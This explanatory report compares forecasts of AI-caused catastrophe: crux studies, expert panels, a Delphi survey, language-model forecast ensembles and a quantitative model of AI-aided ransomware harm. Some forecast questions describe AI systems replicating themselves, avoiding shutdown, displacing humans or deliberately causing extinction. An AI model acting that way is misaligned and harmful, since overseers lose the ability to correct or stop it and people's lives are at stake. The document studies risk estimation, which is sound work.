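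Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. Otherwise, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. She therefore expects a 35% chance of moving by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving by 4.3 points, an average of 5.6 points. If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, her estimate would move to either 100% or 0%, an average change of 32 points.

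By that measure, the question gives Alice about a sixth of what certainty would. The institute used a different measure, based on the logarithmic score, because it considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. By the institute's measure, the question gives her only about 2% of what certainty would, though it would still have ranked among the concerned group's better cruxes. A reader who sees only the 2% could easily think that the answer would hardly change Alice's estimate.

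Each participant's own best crux scored higher, with a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These medians are probably somewhat too high, because participants spent ten minutes or less on most answers, and the highest of several dozen rough scores is likely to be high partly by luck.

A crux can also be useful because it narrows the disagreement between two people. The institute paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much closer each question would bring them. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median pair for this question were participants with the aliases Blake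 and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The institute combined the two forecasts of the finding into a single chance of about 22%. It reported that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The 5% is a reduction in disagreement measured on the logarithmic scale, but the institute seems to have applied it to the gap in points. A plain average of the last two gaps in the table is about 21.7, so the gap would shrink by closer to one point.

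Even the expected narrowing of one point depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. If Blake's 15% is correct, it is 20.9. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from treating the finding as less likely than Yael does. The same is broadly true of the two groups, whose median forecasts for this finding were 1% and 25%. They would converge mostly because 2030 arrived without bad news and the concerned group lowered its estimate a little. Bad news would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

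No question about 2030 could have changed the sceptics' estimates much on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Whose opinion counts

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% and the median sceptic's would stay the same. This question is also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates,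 and the concerned participants would then become more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated someone else's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to defer to that person. That is reasonable, but it makes each estimate depend partly on whose judgement a person trusts, which nobody could guess from the 0.1% or 25% alone.

Some popular topics had very little effect on the estimates. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate at all if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government made companies test AI systems before release. But if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would consider catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would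 show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

These conditional forecasts are also unstable. One question described a hypothetical in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. With ten minutes to think, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. With about an hour, the median was 17%, which is lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

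### A thousand years instead of eighty

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. When the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023, the medians were 2045 and 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". (Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.)

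The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. Power in the physical world requires robots, which may improve more slowly than software. AI might also run short of useful training data. And people might build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of the cost or by choice. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

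At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI (through misuse, by accident or on the AI's own initiative), the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
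| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns needn't add up.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took as its main lesson from the institute's work that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is correct, but the two sides agree less than this suggests. A miserable world would count as a catastrophe even if AI had killed nobody, and a forecast for the year 3023 can't be much more than a guess.

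The sceptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 seems more important. It is about sixty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by the same date, so their low estimate of existential catastrophe did not mean that they expected AI to be harmless. Several of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Among the extinction questions in the wider survey, the groups disagreed most about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a factor of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. The sceptics gave a higher median than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, for the chance that misuse of AI would badly reduce human well-being. The main dispute was therefore about whether AI systems would develop goals that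 gave them a reason to kill everyone, and whether they could do it.

### Slow change or a stronger species

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to assumptions the participants brought with them. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter.

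Evidence can sometimes change even a starting point. One concerned participant lowered an estimate based on the history of early humans after learning that *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record of wiping out its closest relatives than they had thought. But nobody can look up whether AI is more like a new species or more like electricity, and that choice of comparison may account for most of the difference between 0.1% and 25%.

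The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. Like Carlsmith and Soares, they disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events. The sceptics said extinction would need one, while the concerned group said survival would. The sceptics considered an untested theory weak evidence, however sensible each step sounds, and thought a demonstration of dangerous behaviour would be stronger.

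A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study doubted that this was a general difference in outlook. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject, they aren't necessarily biased, though they could still be wrong, but if they trust such arguments only about AI, this may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to argue at length because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. A sceptic can point to that record, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. A third commenter accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever forces people to make them. This commenter thought the argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with excellent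 forecasting records was a very bad sign for it. The two sides' motives also seemed uneven to the commenter, since AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%.

The failure to persuade is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute chose sceptics who had heard months of argument in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. A superforecaster persuaded by those arguments would not have qualified. The same problem applies to the concerned group, whom the institute chose because it expected them to be worried. A study of a single subject also can't settle the question of special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people differ in the same way in other debates, which would be a fair test.

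### Which questions to watch

Over much the same period, the institute tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in world population below 5,000. Each interview produced a branching diagram in which one event changes the chance of the next. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. They then compared 13 of the 75 with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites.

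Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest score, 6.3% of what certainty would provide, went to a scenario in which AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual. The second highest, 3.6%, went to one in which AI systems take away people's rights by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The popular questions all scored below 0.3%, including a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation.

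The ratings came from eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, so "informative" means informative to them. In the small sample of experts, questions about whether researchers had learned to align AI mattered more. The sceptics in the debate had similarly preferred concrete harms as evidence. This is a sensible standard, but it makes their estimates less useful as a warning, because the event that would raise them most is one in which many people have already died.

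One crux in the 2023 debate was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or one of the open Millennium Prize problems. A panel would have to agree that the key ideas came from an AI system. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%.

Both groups forecast that such a solution would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% and 23.75%. But those were ten-minute answers, and people may be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, yet within two months three of them had lowered theirs because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously.

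On the METR question, testers could report the dangerous abilities at any time. But most of the expected agreement depends on testers not finding them, which nobody can be sure of until the end of 2030.

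## Forecasts from 2026: two expert panels and an ensemble of language models

Three forecasts of AI catastrophe from 2026 also cover the period to about the end of 2030. The median AI expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, gave a 0.3% chance. A panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gave at least a 10% chance to each of 18 kinds of AI catastrophe, and 21.5% to the most likely one. The median forecast of four language models was 0.47%. The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, mostly because the studies define catastrophe differently.

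### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's members answered their ninth survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold. This time the panellists gave their own probabilities, whereas the forecasts the institute misreported in 2025 were panellists' predictions of one another's votes.

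They also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Assumption about progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
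|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

In its summary, the institute says rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is 12.5. Although the ratio is smaller for the later dates, the difference grows from 0.9 percentage points by 2030 to 8 by 2100. Based on the experts' medians, nine-tenths of the century's risk comes after 2030, even if AI outdoes the best humans at almost everything by then.

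The forecasts that assume no particular rate of progress have to lie between those for slow and rapid progress, and they do. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the forecasts would imply that the experts gave rapid progress a probability of 24% in the 2030 column, 25% in the 2050 column and 38% in the 2100 column. One consistent person's forecasts would imply the same probability each time, but these are medians, which may come from different people, and progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

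The fivefold difference can't safely be attributed to faster AI progress alone. A world with rapid AI progress may also be one where companies compete fiercely or governments do little, and forecasters who imagine that world will account for those things too. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

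The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.13%. LEAP's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, after four years in which AI improved faster than either group had expected. The difference between 12% and 5% doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's experts are different people, and many of the tournament's experts came from communities that already considered AI a threat to humanity.

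These figures also don't show what each forecaster counts as caused by AI. The institute asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes and about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two forecasters might therefore expect the same war or epidemic, with AI playing the same part in it, but give different estimates of AI risk.

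### The same experts at a lower threshold

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, about thirty times the 2% for a catastrophe by the same date. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters had been the less worried group in the tournament, but doubting that AI will kill a tenth of humanity is no particular reason to doubt that it will kill fifty people. Forecasters most often expected the event to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

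Both groups also gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen by 2031, assuming that it happens by 2050. Combined with the experts' 62% for 2050, that implies about a 15% chance by 2031. This figure is rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products, but it is about fifty times the 0.3% that the same experts gave to a catastrophe by 2030. Since both forecasts came from the same panel and survey, and the extra year explains little of the difference, nearly all of it comes from lowering the threshold.

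The other panel's figures are also about 15%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

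The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something that has no price. The scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group that helped run the study, includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a global breakdown of truth and trust in this last category. The table gives the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from each of the five risks it rated most severe overall. "Business as usual" means that governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the other scenario, they add practical and cost-effective measures.

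| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (companies or states racing one another) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold. The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still in practice, since Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some AI risks already do more damage than that each year. Smaller losses can also add up to $100 billion without anything that looks like a disaster. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly.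 AI is responsible for only some of those losses, but $20 billion a year is enough to reach the top of the scale if losses are added up over five years.

LEAP's smaller event and the Delphi study's catastrophe share a $100 billion threshold, but the alternative threshold is 50 deaths for LEAP and a million for the Delphi study. A single transport accident could therefore meet LEAP's definition, while the Delphi definition would probably be easiest to meet through financial losses. If LEAP's experts had answered the Delphi question, they might have given less than 15%, because small accidents would no longer count, or more, because harm to democracy would count.

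### Why the Delphi figures are still higher

The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference between the panels' estimates. LEAP's 15% covers every way AI might cause the event, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to one of 24 categories. Forecasts about democracy also suggest that the Delphi panel was more pessimistic. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies now among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Delphi panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030, ten years earlier and without assuming rapid progress. The comparison is loose because harm from power centralisation could also count as catastrophic through financial losses.

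Some of the remaining difference comes from what the experts had to assume. Practical measures roughly halved the figures for the most severe risks, and LEAP's ordinary forecasts already allow for whatever governments are likely to do. LEAP's experts expect them to do a fair amount. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. (Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because the company had already released them.)

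The Delphi figures are also means, whereas LEAP reports medians. In AI Impacts' poll of researchers, a minority gave very high answers, which made the mean three times the median. High answers may have raised the Delphi means in a similar way. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The response format may also have raised the answers. An expert who had no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, which is close to the panel's highest figures for catastrophe. The experts can't all have done this, since six of the 24 risks ended up below 10%. But an expert needs some confidence to put only one of the 100 points on the last level, and five boxes make an answer such as 0.3% look odd, as percentages seem to have done in the institute's survey of college graduates.

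Participants decided which of the 24 risks they were experts in and rated only those. Someone who has spent years on cyberattacks knows more about them than most people, but may have chosen the work out of concern. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. About 20% of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey. The researchers chose specialists over forecasters because few generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason for a study meant mainly to rank the risks, but a weaker one if readers treat the percentages as forecasts.

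Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%. When they compare their results with earlier forecasting studies, which had found chances of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, they note that their own threshold is much lower.

These warnings are less prominent in the publicity. The study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives as its first takeaway that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. It defines "catastrophic" further down. A University of Queensland press release (2026) gives the threshold but introduces the result with "if no action is taken to reduce risk". That differs from business as usual, under which people would continue their current efforts to reduce risk.

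The web page also calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. That seems right for a million deaths but is much less obvious for $100 billion in losses, which might be spread over five years and millions of victims. The published percentages don't show how much of the 10% comes from each outcome.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability across the 18 risks, and they warn against inferring a high one because the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks depended on the same few developments, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely risk. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon that someone makes with the help of AI would belong under both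 "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### An interval around a mean

Saeri and colleagues report the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities as "21.5% [16.9, 26.4]". The range in brackets reflects only the sampling error of the panel's mean, though a reader could easily think it contains the true risk or most of the experts' answers.

We can estimate the spread of individual answers from the bracketed interval for the mean and the number of people who rated each risk, which was between 34 and 163. The standard deviation of the answers must have been about 14 percentage points if 34 people rated this risk, and about 31 if 163 did. In either case, many experts must have given answers outside the interval.

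The interval also leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts across all questions.

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in 2040 and another expects it in 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each forecaster's own uncertainty has a variance of 100. The two central dates are each ten years from their average, which adds another 100. Combining the forecasts and weighting them equally therefore gives a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 years. Anyone who saw only the central dates, or only one forecaster's range, would miss half of that variance.

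LEAP's even split is an average over many questions, so it may not hold for the catastrophe forecasts. It would also be hard to interpret there. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the same arithmetic counts any probability other than 0% or 100% as uncertainty within the forecaster. If five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, disagreement accounts for only about a third of the variance, even though the highest answer is 50,000 times the lowest. For rare events, the individual answers are more useful than the split.

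### Four models and their median

The institute began publishing forecasts by language models in September 2026, on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests, taking one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches every week, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the sources it relied on most.

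The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. The table compares the first results, from 10 September, with the medians of LEAP's experts from three months earlier. Both use the threshold of a tenth of the world's population.

| Catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
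| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts for 2030 are close to the experts', but their forecasts for 2050 are three times as high. Almost all of the difference is in the figures for AI. Subtracting these from the 2050 totals leaves 2.5 percentage points for other causes in AIRO and 2.2 in LEAP, though subtracting medians gives only a rough guide. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are slightly above those LEAP's experts gave assuming rapid progress. Perhaps the models' forecasts are based on an expectation of rapid progress, but we can't confirm that from the medians alone.

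The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. The range shows how much the four models disagreed, but it doesn't show how uncertain any of the forecasts is, and four is a very small sample.

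Changing the line-up of models can also move the median, even when nothing has happened in the world. Suppose the middle two forecasts are 5.5% and 6.5%, and a new model that forecasts 7% replaces Opus 5. The median rises from 6% to 6.75%. Someone watching the dashboard might reasonably think the danger had grown.

AIRO also has forecasts for smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents, and incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions. Each threshold can be met by deaths or by an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. The scale equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million a death, and here the institute does intend the two to be equivalent. A forecast for "100,000 deaths" may therefore be mostly a forecast of financial losses. At the same rate, the $100 billion that the Delphi study pairs with a million deaths would equal only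 about 45,000 deaths.

The dashboard's conditional forecasts use a much smaller change in AI progress than LEAP's scenarios do. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the capabilities index in six months, then repeats its risk forecasts assuming a higher or lower score than expected. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

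LEAP's experts raised their forecast for 2030 from 0.3% to 1%, a factor of 3.3, when they assumed rapid progress. The two results are compatible, because AIRO's is about a mild surprise over six months and LEAP's is about AI matching the best humans within a few years. AIRO's version depends on a test score that everyone will soon know, but that score may be a poor measure of what makes AI dangerous.

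### Are the models a separate source of evidence?

The models' forecasts may not be independent of the experts', because the models can search the web, where LEAP's results and many other human estimates are easy to find. If the forecasts were independent, the models' median for 2030, which is near LEAP's, would be some confirmation of it, and their higher figure for 2050 would give the experts a reason to reconsider. Averaging AIRO's 6% with LEAP's 2% may count some of the same opinions twice.

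Turning off web access wouldn't solve the problem, because published estimates are also in the training data. The models that Kauk questioned had no web access, and their answers still clustered around 10%. Newer models' answers varied less than older models', with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. We would expect this if companies train on more and more of the same text. Telling the models to reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, though we might expect it to if they were working out the answer.

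But simple copying doesn't explain all of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. AIRO's models also didn't just repeat LEAP's figure for 2050. They may have drawn on several published numbers, including much higher ones such as the 25% that the institute attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Combining those numbers could produce an estimate that differs from each of them but adds no new information.

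Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data. An easier experiment would be to block pages containing such figures from AIRO's searches and see how far the forecasts move. This would test only the influence of what the models read while forecasting, but if the median fell from 6% to 2% or rose to 15%, it would show that the median depends heavily on other people's numbers.

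Language models also give different answers when asked the same question again. In Kauk's study, only 54% of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from repeating the question. Averaging five runs raised the share to 85%. AIRO's models do much more research before they answer, so their answers may vary less, but small weekly movements on the dashboard probably don't mean much.

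AIRO is easier to examine than a survey in one respect. Its models give reasons and name their main sources for each forecast, so a reader can check whether it relies on LEAP, a news story or an argument about how AI might kill people. The stated reasons may not be what produced the number, but most expert surveys offer nothing comparable for each answer.

### Parity on short questions

The institute's main argument for taking the models seriously is their accuracy on other questions. It runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers are soon known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems became statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google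 DeepMind. None of these systems is among AIRO's first four models. Cassi's, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, gathers up-to-date information and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute's most important caveat was that its superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they had also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Even so, newer evidence points to near-parity between professional forecasters and bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. A year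 earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

A more serious problem for AIRO is that the accuracy may depend on market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the going price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse on these questions than they would have by repeating the price. None was demonstrably better than the price after allowing for the number of entries. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

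The superforecasters also had the market price, and only they and Cassi's system came close to showing a real advantage over it, so these results don't show that AI systems forecast worse than humans. They suggest that many models forecast well when given a good number to start from, but poorly otherwise. For a catastrophe by 2050, the closest equivalent to a market price is a published human estimate, and no one knows how accurate those estimates are.

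Even if language models matched superforecasters' accuracy on short-term questions, their long-run estimates would remain uncertain. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, yet they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3% respectively. A model as accurate as the superforecasters on short-term questions could therefore give either estimate, or a different one.

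There is also reason to doubt language models' forecasts about something that grows as quickly as AI. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models on series that grow faster and faster and may then fall. In one experiment, they generated 50 artificial epidemics, showed the models the early rise in cases and asked for a range of possible values further ahead. More capable models gave worse forecasts for these epidemics, but better ones for series that rose in a straight line before a similar fall. On real measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate twenty weeks ahead.

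The errors were mostly at the top of the range. Stronger models raised their high estimates to follow the growth but left their low estimates about the same. When one of them, Opus 4.6, forecast Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. The more expensive models in Kauk's study similarly gave much higher upper bounds on the risk from AI but only slightly higher lower bounds.

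If AIRO's models extrapolate AI progress in the same way, their 6% for 2050 may be too high. But this is far from certain. AIRO's questions are about whether an event will happen, not how large a quantity will become. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about a simulated world. Telling the models what the numbers represented also reversed the problem for COVID-19 cases, though it made no difference for hyperinflation. ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions can't reveal this weakness, so a system could have it and still match the superforecasters there. The institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 that require a range as an answer.

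## Risk models for cyberattacks and epidemics aided by AI

Researchers have also used language models in place of human experts to study particular dangers, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. These studies estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack and how much AI adds to it, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. The researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's success, or in the resulting harm, due to help from AI.

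SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method for making numeric estimates of AI risk in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers want to be able to say, for example, that if an AI system scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

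### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

The method starts with choosing scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack gives 560 possibilities. Murray and colleagues kept nine, mostly ones that have often happened before and in which they expected AI to help. The nine range in sophistication from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing designs for missiles and aircraft.

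The second step is to split each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the risk:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The third step is to estimate each factor assuming that attackers get no useful help from AI. In the most fully documented scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom.

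| Factor | Best estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | Probably between 1 and 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Probably between 75 and 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps that can fail, each 50% to 90% likely to succeed |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | About $650,000 to recover, plus an average ransom of $165,000 |

Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. About 128 of these attempts succeed, and at $0.8 million each they do about $102 million of damage.

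A reader can follow the reasoning behind each of these numbers. To get ten groups, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 gangs and individuals who use ransomware from larger suppliers, and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in by the method in the scenario. The second 40% comes from a single source. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. That is a slightly different measure, but using 80% instead of 40% would double the number of groups and therefore the total.

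The figure of 200 attempts can be checked in a similar way. Murray and colleagues estimate from past cases that each criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a group of ten. But 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success produce only about 13 successes. They chose the lower number because they doubted that ten people could manage many more attempts. With 35 successes per group, the total would be about $280 million.

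They also compared the model with reported ransom payments. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms worldwide, which is fairly close to the reported total of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, so the comparison doesn't test the rest.

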